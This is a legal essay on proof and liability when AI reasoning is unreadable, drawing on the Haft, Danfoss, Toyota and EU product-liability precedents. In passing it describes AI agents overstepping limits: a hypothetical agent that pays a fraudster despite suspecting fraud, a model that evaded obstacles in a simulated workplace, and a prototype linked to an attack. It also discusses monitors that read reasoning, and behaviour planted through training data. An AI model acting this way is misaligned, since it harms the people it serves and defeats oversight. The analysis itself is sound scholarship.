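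The record should also name the model that generated any artificial data, since subliminal learning would make the model's identity more informative than the text itself. But a signature can't prove that the record is complete, because a developer could sign one dataset and secretly train on a second as well. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), address this by having the developer save the model's weights at intervals during training. A checker can then repeat part of the training with the recorded data and see whether it produces the same weights, within a small margin for hardware differences.

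Repeating 1% of the training costs about 1% as much as the original run. It would probably expose a developer that had left a large dataset out of its records, because the extra data would affect many stretches of the training. But if someone had planted a behaviour with a few documents in a single stretch, a checker who repeated randomly chosen stretches would have only a 1% chance of including that one.

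## Two court rulings that put the burden on whoever made proof impossible

A signed record of training data helps only if the developer made one. Courts have already dealt with defendants who never created the evidence or kept it to themselves. A California court in 1970 and a European court in 1989 both moved the burden of proof to the defendant. The California defendant had run a swimming pool, and the European one a payroll, in a way that left the claimants without evidence. But in both cases the claimants first had to show more than a lack of evidence.

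### The missing lifeguard

In June 1961 Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark drowned in the pool of a motel in Palm Springs, California. Another guest had seen them laughing together on two rubber rafts. When he returned more than half an hour later, he saw two bodies under the water at the deep end, and nobody knows what happened in between.

State law required the motel to provide a lifeguard or put up a sign saying there was none, and it had done neither. It also had no depth markings or rescue pole. Haft's widow and daughter sued, but the jury found for the motel. The California Supreme Court ordered a new trial in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), and its unanimous opinion, written by Justice Tobriner, changed what each side had to prove.

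The motel had broken mandatory safety rules, so it was negligent as a matter of law. It argued that a sign would have satisfied the law, so its only failure was not putting one up. It added that a sign would have made no difference because anyone could see there was no lifeguard. Tobriner rejected this. An owner can easily claim that a swimmer would have ignored a sign, and a dead swimmer's family can hardly disprove it. The law's main requirement was to provide a lifeguard, so an owner who provided neither a lifeguard nor a sign had to answer for the missing lifeguard.

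Negligence alone did not make the motel liable, because someone still had to show whether a lifeguard would have saved the two swimmers. A claimant who lacks evidence of causation normally loses, but here the evidence was missing largely because of the negligence. A lifeguard's main job is to rescue people, but an attentive one also sees how accidents happen, so by not hiring one, the motel had also left the swimmers' family without a witness.

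Tobriner set two conditions for moving the burden of proof. There must be a substantial probability that the defendant's negligence was a cause of the accident, and the negligence must have made it practically impossible for the claimant to prove this conclusively. The family met both. The pool was small and the Hafts were alone in it, so an attentive lifeguard would have noticed they were in trouble. Tobriner thought the evidence came close to proving causation even under the ordinary rule. The motel now had to prove that the lack of a lifeguard was not a cause of the deaths.

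The court relied partly on *Summers v. Tice*, its own 1948 decision. Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third at the same moment, and one pellet hit him. He could not tell who had fired it, so the court made each hunter prove that the shot was not his own. Tobriner considered the case against the motel stronger in one respect, because the lack of a witness at the pool was a foreseeable result of not hiring a lifeguard. The hunters were careless to shoot in that direction, but it was a coincidence that they fired together and made the pellet untraceable.

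He also gave an economic reason. All the motel's guests had benefited from the money it saved on lifeguards, so it was fairer to spread the cost of an unexplained death among them, through higher room prices, than to leave it with one family. The same argument could apply to a model that is cheaper because nobody can read its reasoning, since its customers share the savings.

The motel could still win the new trial by proving that a lifeguard would not have helped. It could also argue that Morris Haft's own carelessness barred the claim for his death.

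### Pay that nobody could compare

The Danish company Danfoss paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements based mainly on flexibility, training and seniority. Employees knew their total pay, but not how the company had applied each criterion to them. A woman who earned less than a man doing the same work could not find out why.

A union brought a claim on behalf of two women, one in the laboratory and one in the warehouse, and showed that men in their grades earned more on average. In 1985 an arbitration board ruled that the comparison covered too few workers to prove discrimination. The union tried again with the pay of 157 workers from 1982 to 1986, and showed that the men earned 6.85% more on average. The board asked Europe's highest court which side had to prove what.

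A gap of that size does not prove discrimination, because the men might have worked there longer. To check, the union would have needed to compare men and women with the same seniority and training, and only Danfoss knew how it had rewarded seniority and training. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided the case in *Handels- og Kontorfunktionærernes Forbund i Danmark* (1989), known as *Danfoss*. It held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer has to prove that it does not discriminate.

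The Court reasoned that women in this position can compare only averages, so they would have no effective way to enforce equal pay in court if an average gap were not enough to shift the burden of proof. EU law required member states to provide effective means of enforcement, and the Court concluded that they had to adjust their rules on the burden of proof where enforcement would otherwise be ineffective.

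To meet its burden, Danfoss would have to explain how it had applied its criteria, and so make its pay system transparent. The Court also set out which explanations it would accept. Seniority needed no special justification, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. An employer could reward training, or a willingness to work varying hours, if that was important for the employee's specific tasks. But if "flexibility" meant quality of work, and applying it systematically disadvantaged women, the employer could not justify the result. The Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally of lower quality, so the employer must have misapplied the criterion.

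Moving the burden gave Danfoss a reason to disclose how it set pay, because it knew the answer and could win by explaining it. In *Haft*, the motel knew no more about the drownings than the family did, so moving the burden could not produce the missing witness. It mainly decided who would pay if the cause remained unknown.

### From *Meister* to the Pay Transparency Directive

An individual job applicant usually has no statistics to offer as evidence. Galina Meister, a Russian systems engineer, applied twice to the German company Speech Design for a job as an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. She suspected discrimination because of her sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person the company had hired.

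*Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012) went against Meister on the main point. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave her no right to the file she had requested. But it added that a company's refusal to provide any information could count, together with other facts, towards a presumption of discrimination. The company did not dispute that Meister was qualified, yet it had not interviewed her after either advertisement. The German courts had to decide whether these facts and the refusal were enough to establish that presumption.

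The Dutch legal commentator Veldman (2012) described the result as a chicken-and-egg problem. A claimant needs information to raise a presumption, but may need the presumption to make the employer provide it. *Meister* helps only if the claimant already has other evidence.

The European Union's *Directive (UE) 2023/970* (2023), known in English as the Pay Transparency Directive, gives workers the right that Meister lacked, at least for pay. They can ask how their employer sets their pay and what colleagues doing the same work earn on average, and larger employers must regularly report their pay gaps. Under Article 18, an employer that has not met these transparency duties must prove that it did not discriminate, even if the worker has no statistics. This rule does not apply if the employer proves that its breach was manifestly unintentional and minor. Courts can also order an employer to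 disclose confidential evidence, as long as they have effective ways to protect it.

The preamble, in the text issued by the Council of the European Union, cites *Danfoss* as the basis for this rule. It describes the Court as having moved the burden "irrespective of the worker showing a prima facie case", where a prima facie case means enough initial evidence to call for an answer. That overstates the ruling, since the union had to show a pay gap across many employees. The lawmakers had good reason to go further than the judges, because an employer that withholds its pay figures can prevent a worker from ever showing a gap. But anyone arguing that opacity alone should move the burden has to rely on the 2023 legislation rather than *Danfoss*.

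Nobody knows yet how well the rule works. The deadline for adopting it into national law passed in June 2026. More than three months later, only Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia had fully done so, according to Euractiv's *Règles de transparence salariale*.

### Lost proof as an injury in itself

In *Haft* and *Danfoss*, the missing proof affected how courts would decide claims about other harms, death in *Haft* and unequal pay in *Danfoss*. Porat and Stein's theory of evidential damage treats the loss of proof as an injury in itself. On this view, the motel wronged the Haft family even if no lifeguard could have saved the swimmers.

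Compensating victims for the value their claims have lost produces a different result from shifting the burden of proof, as a hypothetical AI case shows.

Suppose that 100 companies use the same AI agent for bookkeeping, and at each one the agent pays €1 million to a fraudster who sent a fake invoice. In 40 cases, the agent detected signs of fraud but paid anyway, because its developer had carelessly trained it to prioritize finishing tasks above everything else. In the other 60, the invoice would have fooled a careful human bookkeeper. The payment records look the same in all 100 cases.

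If the agent had written out all its reasoning in text, the 40 companies could have proved their claims and the developer would have paid €40 million. If the agent reasons in internal numbers, no company can show which group it belongs to. Under the ordinary burden of proof, the developer pays nothing, so the unreadable design has saved it €40 million. If the developer bears the burden, it can't prove its innocence in any of the cases and pays €100 million. Under Porat and Stein's measure, each company's chance of success has fallen from 40% to zero, so each receives €400,000 and the developer pays €40 million in total.

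Compensation for evidential damage therefore removes what the developer gained from the unreadable design, without charging it for the 60 frauds it did not cause. But it is less fair to individual companies, because those the developer harmed recover less than half of their loss, and the others receive €400,000 they could not have won with full evidence.

The calculation also depends on how much the written reasoning would have revealed. If the text had shown the agent's suspicion in only half of the 40 cases, the total would fall to €20 million. If written reasoning keeps becoming less informative, as it did from Sol to Astra, victims lose less when a developer omits it and would receive less compensation. A court would have to estimate the value of text that never existed, probably from the developer's tests of how well monitors perform with and without written reasoning.

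Porat and Stein's remedy is for negligent damage, so the companies would also have to show that the developer chose its design carelessly. Given the Frontier Model Forum's brief on monitorability, the developer could hardly claim that the loss of evidence was unforeseeable. Whether a careful developer would have chosen differently depends on the cost. If training a model costs €1 billion, avoiding looping would add about €80 million to €220 million, based on the savings in the research Raschka cites. At €400,000 per claim, the lost proof would outweigh that extra cost only after 200 to 550 claims, even if looping removed all written reasoning, which it does not. A court might therefore excuse a developer that used looping but blame one whose design hid all the reasoning and saved very little money.

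### Why California refused a separate claim

In *Cedars-Sinai Medical Center v. Superior Court* (1998), the California Supreme Court rejected a claim similar to Porat and Stein's. A boy had sued a hospital over injuries he blamed on a lack of oxygen during his birth. The hospital could not find some of the records, including the strips that recorded his heartbeat during labour. His lawyers accused it of destroying them on purpose and wanted to sue for the destruction as a separate wrong.

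The court worried about lawsuits leading to more lawsuits. The loser of a case cannot sue a witness for lying, partly because disputes might then never end, and the judges thought the same approach should apply to destroyed evidence. They also pointed to existing remedies: a jury may infer that a party suppressed evidence because it was unfavourable, a judge may impose sanctions, and destroying evidence can be a crime.

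Another reason was that nobody could say what harm the destruction had done. The strips might have shown that the hospital was at fault or helped its defence, so a jury would have to guess what they contained and how they would have affected the verdict. The court also feared that people and companies would keep useless records indefinitely to protect themselves from such claims.

A year later, in *Temple Community Hospital v. Superior Court*, the court also refused to allow such claims against people outside the original lawsuit. Courts in some other states, including Ohio and Alaska, do allow lawsuits over deliberately destroyed evidence. But California's judges refused to create a separate claim even for deliberate destruction, so they are very unlikely to create one against a developer whose model never produced the evidence.

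The reasons in *Cedars-Sinai* count for less against a rule like the one in *Haft*. Shifting the burden of proof doesn't lead to another lawsuit, because the court settles everything in the original case. Existing remedies, including federal Rule 37(e), also do little when the evidence never existed.

The uncertainty about harm is harder to answer. In *Haft*, nobody knew what a lifeguard would have seen, but the pool was small and nearly empty, so a lifeguard would probably have saved the swimmers. A court that shifted the burden of proof without such evidence would be guessing, which the judges in *Cedars-Sinai* refused to do. The concern about useless records has a counterpart in AI, where fear of liability might lead developers to choose readable designs even for systems that could do little damage.

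### How far the rulings fit an AI model

Like a lifeguard, readable reasoning can both prevent harm and provide evidence of it. A monitor that reads the reasoning may stop an AI agent in time, and investigators can read it afterwards. A crash recorder only provides evidence, so leaving it out could not have caused the crash. *Haft* is therefore a better precedent for models that developers monitor during operation than for missing logs.

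A claimant would still need evidence that a monitor would probably have prevented the harm. Suppose a monitor that sees only an agent's actions stops 30 out of 100 bad payments, while one that also reads the agent's reasoning stops those 30 and another 50. If a payment got past a developer's monitor that had no reasoning to read, the chance that readable reasoning would have stopped it is 50 out of 70, or about 71%. A claimant with such figures could prove causation under the ordinary civil standard. If the better monitor stops only 50 of the 100 payments, the chance falls to 20 out of 70, or about 29%. The claimant would then need a shifted burden, but a court might not consider 29% a "substantial probability".

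The bigger obstacle is that the burden moved only on causation, and only after the family had proved that the motel broke a safety law. No comparable law requires an AI model to reason in readable text, and the logging duties in the EU's AI Act probably let developers record only inputs and outputs. Recommendations from researchers or an industry body can help show what a careful developer would do, but not following them isn't automatically negligent. Without a specific legal duty, a claimant would first have to persuade a court, without help from *Haft*, that the design itself was negligent or defective.

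*Danfoss* required a sign of discrimination besides the opacity, though not a breach of a transparency duty. An opaque AI system that screens job applicants can produce the same kind of sign by rejecting women more often than men across thousands of applications. Statistics are less useful for rare accidents. Suppose that comparable bookkeeping agents make one serious error in 10,000 payments, and an opaque agent makes three. An agent no worse than the others would make three or more by chance about 8% of the time. The probability that such an agent would make 30 or more errors in 100,000 payments is below one in a million.

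Someone injured in a single accident is in the same position as the two women whose claim failed in 1985. The union could gather better statistics because employees knew their total pay. But people injured by an AI system don't usually know about one another, and perhaps only the developer or its business customers know how often it fails. Public reporting of incidents would help claimants even if it revealed nothing about how the model reasons.

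Some developers also differ from Danfoss in what they can explain. A developer that refuses to reveal its training data could end the uncertainty by disclosing it, and a shifted burden would push it to do so, as it did Danfoss. But a developer whose model reasons in internal numbers may have nothing useful to disclose about why the model acted as it did. Its test results may show that such behaviour is rare, but not what happened in a particular incident. Like the motel, it would then lose any case in which the cause remained unknown.

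Lawmakers could avoid some of these difficulties by copying Article 18. They would define what developers must record or disclose, and shift the burden of proof to developers that ignore this duty, except for minor slips. The European Parliament's proposal on copyright and training data takes this approach. But a developer could meet every disclosure duty and still build a model that nobody can read. OpenAI reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Under a rule that penalises only secrecy, that report would have kept the burden of proof on anyone the model harmed.

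## Toyota's untestable software and American product liability

Experts may be unable to explain an accident even after a developer gives them access to its system. In lawsuits over Toyotas that accelerated by themselves, outside engineers spent about 18 months reading the software that controlled the engine, but they could not say for certain which fault had caused a fatal crash in Oklahoma. The jury in *Bookout v. Toyota* (2013) still held the company liable for the crash.

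### The crash and the source code

In September 2007 Jean Bookout was leaving a highway in her 2005 Camry when she lost control of its speed. The foot brake did not stop the car, so she pulled the parking brake, which left skid marks on the exit ramp. The car crossed the road at the bottom and hit an embankment. Her friend Barbara Schwarz died of her injuries, and Bookout took five months to recover, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota.

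The Camry had no mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and the throttle, the valve that controls the engine's power by letting in air. Sensors measured the pedal's position, and a computer used their readings to control a motor that opened the throttle. Bookout's lawyers argued that the computer had kept the throttle open against her wishes.

*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides Barr showed the jury as an expert for the plaintiffs, explains how this could happen. The computer ran 24 programs, called tasks, side by side. One of them, which the court called Task X to protect Toyota's secrets, read the pedal and calculated how far to open the throttle. Another task moved the throttle motor to that position. One wrong bit in the computer's memory could stop Task X, and the motor could then stay at its last position whatever the driver did with the accelerator.

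Toyota had built in several protections, but Barr found gaps in all of them. Five fail-safe modes were part of Task X, so they stopped when it did. A "watchdog", which should restart a computer when its software hangs, could not detect the loss of most tasks. A separate chip reacted only when the driver's use of the brake changed. In vehicle tests, a driver who was already touching the brake when Task X stopped had to take their foot completely off the pedal before the chip acted, which most people would be very unlikely to do in a runaway car.

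Restarting the car cleared the fault, and Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific defect with complete certainty because Toyota's design "deletes" the evidence. An earlier NASA investigation supports part of this complaint. The software appendix to its report, *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011), notes that the car did not record when its processor restarted itself, so nobody could find out afterwards. The 2005 Camry's crash recorder also kept no data from before an impact.

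Barr still thought the loss of Task X was the most likely cause, partly because he had ruled out others. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. Another expert calculated that the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed.

The jury awarded $3 million and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard", which allowed the jurors to consider punitive damages next. Toyota then asked to settle, and the two sides agreed on a confidential amount, according to Beasley Allen, the plaintiffs' law firm. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed the verdict.

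### What "untestable" means

Barr testified that many of the functions in Toyota's code, the named pieces that make up a program, were too complicated to test reliably. He based this on cyclomatic complexity, a measure that the computer scientist Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. To calculate it, an engineer draws the function as a diagram, with a dot for each step and an arrow for each possible move from one step to the next. If the diagram has *E* arrows and *N* dots, the complexity is:

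*M* = *E* − *N* + 2

One of Barr's slides shows a function that returns the larger of two numbers. The function's diagram has four dots (the comparison, the two possible results and the end) and four arrows, so *M* = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. Two tests cover the function, one for each result. In general, *M* is the number of yes-or-no decisions plus one.

Barr counted 67 functions in the Camry's code that scored above 50, a level he called untestable. The function that calculated the throttle angle scored above 100, a level he called unmaintainable because an engineer who fixed one bug would probably create another.

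A function with a score of 50 makes 49 decisions. If they follow one another and each can go either way, there are about 563 trillion (2⁴⁹) routes through the function. A computer testing a million routes per second would need about 18 years to try them all. The 24 tasks raise the same problem because each can be running or stopped, which gives almost 17 million (2²⁴) combinations. The effects of each combination may also depend on the car's speed and what the driver does next.

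But "untestable" is a rule of thumb. Fifty well-chosen tests can cover both outcomes of every decision in such a function, which catches many bugs. A function that looks up one of 60 error messages may score about 60 and still be easy to check, because each input leads to one message. A high score makes undiscovered bugs more likely, but it doesn't prove that any exist, let alone that one caused a crash. Opaque serial depth, which measures how much a language model can compute between readable steps, has a similar limitation.

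A low score on Barr's measure can also be misleading. The program that runs a language model would score as much simpler than Toyota's throttle software. It can be a few hundred lines long and contain few decisions, because almost everything the model does depends on the billions of numbers it learned in training.

### What NASA found and what the jury could infer

Toyota had strong evidence against the theory that software was to blame. At the request of Congress, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the U.S. road safety regulator, had asked NASA's engineers to look for an electronic cause. In ten months they analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and tested cars bought from owners who had complained. They found no electronic fault likely to have caused dangerous acceleration. When the U.S. Department of Transportation released the results in February 2011, Secretary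 Ray LaHood said "the verdict is in". Toyota said that its design ensured such acceleration "cannot occur" in the real world.

NASA had been more careful. It wrote in its report that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing can prove that a modern car's software has no errors, and that the lack of proof against Toyota's system "does not vindicate the system". Toyota had tested its system over 35 million miles, but drivers reported unintended acceleration only about once per 1.4 billion miles. Even if software had caused every reported incident, Toyota could have expected 0.025 incidents in its tests, and so had a 97.5% chance of seeing none.

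The inquiry did find good evidence that software was not a common cause. NASA saw no consistent rise in complaints when Toyota introduced electronic throttles, but a clear rise whenever the subject was in the news. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) describes crashes for which the car had recorded data from before the impact. Except in one case of a trapped pedal, the drivers had been pressing the accelerator and not the brake, or had braked only at the last moment. NHTSA thought the rarer, longer incidents at high speed were probably caused by floor mats trapping the pedals, not by driver error. Toyota had already recalled millions of cars for that problem.

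Barr had more time than NASA and, he says, better information. According to his slides, Toyota wrongly told NASA that the Camry's main memory could detect and correct wrong bits. Toyota also said the software used 41% of a critical area of memory, but Barr calculated up to 94%. NASA never received the code for the separate safety chip. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says his team found the malfunction NASA had looked for. More precisely, the team found a way for the malfunction to happen, which does not settle whether it happened in Bookout's car.

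NASA's general conclusion and the jury's verdict can both be right. Suppose, using invented figures, that software causes one in 20 incidents of this kind and drivers' mistakes cause the other 19. If the evidence about a particular crash is 40 times as likely with a software fault as with a driver's mistake, the odds that software caused it are 40 to 19, a probability of about 68%. That is enough for an American civil court. If the evidence is only ten times as likely with a software fault, the probability is about 34% and the plaintiff should lose.

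Much depended on the physical evidence. Graham Esdale, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, told Safety Research & Strategies that the verdict rested partly on the skid marks, which he said showed that Bookout was braking. The marks show that she was trying to stop, but a driver who mistakes the accelerator for the brake is also trying to stop, and might also pull the parking brake. The marks are therefore weaker evidence of where her foot was than they first appear, though the testimony that she was alert and using the brakes also supports the claim that she was braking.

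Jurors could also reasonably conclude from the state of the code that Toyota had left a dangerous gap in its protections, and that the loss of Task X would produce a crash like this one. But they could not infer from messy code alone that the code had failed that day. Barr himself told them that any reasonably complex software has bugs, so finding bugs in the Camry's software did not distinguish its crash from any other.

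Engineers were still arguing about the case four years later. One contributor to the mailing-list thread *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case* (2017) wrote that Toyota had every opportunity to challenge the experts in detail and did not. That is a fair criticism of Toyota's defence, but the experts' theory may still be wrong even if Toyota failed to challenge it in detail.

According to a later study for NHTSA, reported by Claims Journal in 2012, the regulator would have to learn to investigate electronic faults that may leave no physical evidence.

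### How American law judges a design

American product liability law distinguishes a manufacturing defect, such as a cracked brake disc in one car, from a design defect, which every car of that model has. For design defects, many states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law. There, the plaintiff has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that without it the product was not reasonably safe. Other states, including Oklahoma, ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect.

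Barr offered an alternative anyway, in which the separate chip would restart the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. NASA had measured such a restart at about 94 milliseconds, too short for a driver to notice. The chip already received the necessary signals and had room for the instructions, so Barr put the extra cost at $0.00 per car. That figure leaves out the engineers' time, but even $5 million of work would add only $5 to each of a million cars. He also pointed out that the 2005 Prius had a better watchdog and the cheaper 2005 Corolla had a memory check the Camry lacked, so Toyota could hardly claim that nobody knew how to build them.

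*Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) puts more of the burden on the manufacturer. Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site when it began to tip. He jumped off, and falling timber injured him. He argued that the loader should have had protections such as outriggers, which are arms that steady a machine. The jury found for the manufacturer, but the California Supreme Court ordered a new trial.

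Under *Barker*, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than ordinary consumers expect. Or the plaintiff can prove that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The manufacturer bears this burden because it holds most of the evidence about the alternatives it rejected. The relevant factors are how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. Justice Tobriner wrote the opinion, as he had in *Haft*, the case about the missing lifeguard.

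Under the malfunction doctrine, many states let a jury infer a defect that the plaintiff cannot identify. The product must have failed in a way that normally happens only when a product is defective, and the evidence must make other causes unlikely. If a new car's steering wheel comes off in the driver's hands, the plaintiff does not have to prove which bolt was loose. Bookout's case partly fit this pattern, since Barr could not name the exact fault and had to rule out floor mats and mechanical problems. But the doctrine is hard to apply to sudden acceleration, because a driver's mistake can look the same from outside.

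### A readable model as the alternative design

A person injured by an AI agent might argue that the developer should have used a model that reasons in readable text. In a state that follows the Restatement, the plaintiff would first have to show that such a model was feasible when the developer released its product. A competitor's model would be the best evidence, as the Prius and the Corolla were against Toyota. The developer's previous model may be weaker evidence, because it could be easier to read but behave worse. For example, a court would probably not call OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a safer design than Astra. Sol was easier to monitor, but it tried to get around obstacles in a simulated workplace far more often.

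As in a claim based on *Haft*, the plaintiff would also need evidence that a monitor reading the reasoning would have stopped the agent in time.

The comparison then has to include both cost and performance. Suppose that an opaque agent handles ten million payments a year and makes 100 harmful errors, with an average loss of $200,000 each. A readable agent is less capable and makes 140 errors, but a monitor reads its reasoning and stops half of them, leaving 70. That is 30 fewer losses a year, which saves $6 million. The readable design is a reasonable alternative if it costs $4 million more to run, but not if it costs $10 million more or makes 200 errors before monitoring.

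The developer has most of these figures, and a plaintiff might need to train a frontier model to produce them independently. *Barker* therefore suits opaque AI better than the Restatement's rule. Under *Barker*, the developer would have to show that its unreadable design was worth the risk, and would lose if it had never measured the alternatives. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that the design caused the injury. If the missing reasoning makes that impossible, *Barker* does not help, and the plaintiff would need a rule like the one in *Haft*, which shifted the burden of proof on causation to the defendant.

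### A malfunction doctrine for AI models

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposes that courts bring the malfunction doctrine into negligence law, which requires a plaintiff to prove that the developer was careless. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without arguing about the model's design or offering any further evidence of carelessness. The jury could still find for either side.

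In legal terms, this meets the burden of production but leaves the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff. Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version in which the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had taken reasonable care. In either version, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model's behaviour caused the injury.

He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers conduct that would be a serious crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. The other covers conduct that violates a clear expectation of safety, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. Neither depends on how the model works, so a court could apply them to a model that nobody can interpret.

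Ramakrishnan argues this partly because plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and may still own shares in those companies. Independent testing organisations rely on the same companies for access. Bookout's lawyers found a team that could spend 18 months examining Toyota's code. Few victims of an AI model could afford such a team, and even that team may be able to read little in the model's weights.

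How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how often it also happens to careful developers. Suppose that careful and careless developers' agents handle equal numbers of tasks, and that the careful developers' agents commit fraud in one task per million and the careless developers' agents in ten. Careless developers are then responsible for ten of every 11 frauds, or 91%. If their rate is only 1.5 per million, their share falls to 60%. Nobody knows how to make a language model fully reliable, so the gap between the two rates may sometimes be small. Ramakrishnan calls an egregious malfunction a powerful but not conclusive sign of negligence, reasoning that the developer either missed a serious risk it should have detected or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

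Some scholars worry that if plaintiffs no longer have to prove fault, they will stop looking for evidence of what companies did wrong. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public. Plaintiffs would still have a reason to investigate, because punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after conversations with ChatGPT, alleges that OpenAI rushed the model to market over the objections of its own safety researchers.

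He prefers his proposal to strict liability, under which a developer pays for damage even if it took every precaution. Suppose a company worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, while the other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. It would have a reason if it could avoid liability by proving that it was careful.

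Ramakrishnan also suggests a tougher rule that legislatures could adopt. After certain catastrophes, a developer would face additional penalties if it had left out a concrete safety precaution that at least one comparable developer was using and the omission was plausibly a cause. Readable reasoning could count as one. Requiring only a plausible cause would help a victim whose proof is missing, but the rule would do little if every developer abandoned readable reasoning at about the same time.

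### Calling a harm unforeseeable

A developer might argue that it could not have foreseen what an opaque model would do. Negligence law generally limits liability to foreseeable harm, so this defence would help a company that knows little about its own product. The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, argues that opacity should not let developers call a harm unforeseeable. Otherwise, a developer that studied its model closely could be liable for an injury, while a competitor that studied its model less would not be liable for the same injury.

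Existing law partly supports this position, because a defendant usually needs to foresee only the general kind of harm, not exactly how it happens. Toyota had to foresee that memory faults happen and that a stuck throttle can kill, but it did not have to predict which bit in Bookout's Camry would change. A developer may have no idea why its agent would commit fraud, but researchers have repeatedly seen models deceive people in tests. Ramakrishnan notes that laws in California and New York already require large developers to publish their precautions against models acting in seriously criminal ways. Those companies would find it hard to claim later that they had not thought of the possibility.

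A developer may foresee a danger and still be unable to prevent it. Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues that negligence law fails when current science cannot predict or prevent a model's behaviour, because a court then cannot identify a precaution the developer should have taken. Weil therefore favours strict liability. Ramakrishnan disagrees, arguing that a court can find it careless to have released the model at all if the remaining risk was too high. This is sound in principle, but a jury would have to weigh a risk that nobody can estimate well against the benefits of an entire product. Judges may hesitate to allow that unless the developer's own tests had given a clear warning.

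### Whether an AI model is a product

The Restatement's rule and *Barker* apply only to products, and courts have often declined to treat software and information as products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design rather than the ideas and expressions in its conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

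That distinction could suit claims about opacity, because a model's architecture and its lack of a log are design features rather than ideas it expresses. But product liability normally requires that someone sold or supplied the product, so it would probably not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI attributes mainly to an unreleased prototype. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence law partly because it has no such gap.

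Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products nationwide and let people harmed by them bring product liability claims in federal court. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

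## The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, already treats AI systems as products, as the AI LEAD Act would throughout the United States. It replaces a 1985 directive and covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service there after 8 December 2026. As before, victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive also includes several presumptions for people who cannot find out what went wrong inside a product, but none applies merely because a developer chose not to create evidence.

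### What makes an AI system defective

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether it runs on the buyer's device or on the developer's servers. Its preamble lists AI systems as software and treats their developers as manufacturers. The directive excludes information from its definition of a product, so if a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, its developer may argue that the advice was only information. The victim may reply that the defective product was the system that produced it.

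A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its design, its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after sale. According to recital 32, a company that designs a product that can behave unexpectedly is still liable for any harm that behaviour causes. A developer therefore can't escape liability just by saying its model is unpredictable.

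Under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is on sale. A competitor's more readable model may therefore help a claimant less than it would in an American state that requires proof of a reasonable alternative design.

### Disclosure orders

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant then has to hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document or attend a hearing. It can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would matter for records as long as the Hugging Face transcripts.

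This duty is a big change in countries where litigants have had little access to each other's files. Belgium's government has acknowledged that it goes beyond the country's existing rules, according to the law firm Reed Smith's survey *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A defendant may have to write new documents, but recital 42 describes these as compiling or classifying the available evidence. A court could therefore ask a defendant to summarize a log, but not to produce one that nobody kept.

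### The presumptions in Article 10

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 gives them five presumptions, all of which the defendant may rebut.

If a defendant fails to disclose evidence as Article 9 requires, the court presumes that the product is defective. This presumption is meant to give companies a reason to comply (recital 46).

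The court also presumes a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Under Recital 46, this includes products that lack the means to record their operation where EU or national law requires it.

An obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use has the same effect. The legislators give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The rule resembles the American malfunction doctrine. It is less useful when the parties disagree about whether the product malfunctioned.

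Courts also presume that a defect caused the damage if the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it. They are to judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, which may be scarce for a new kind of AI system.

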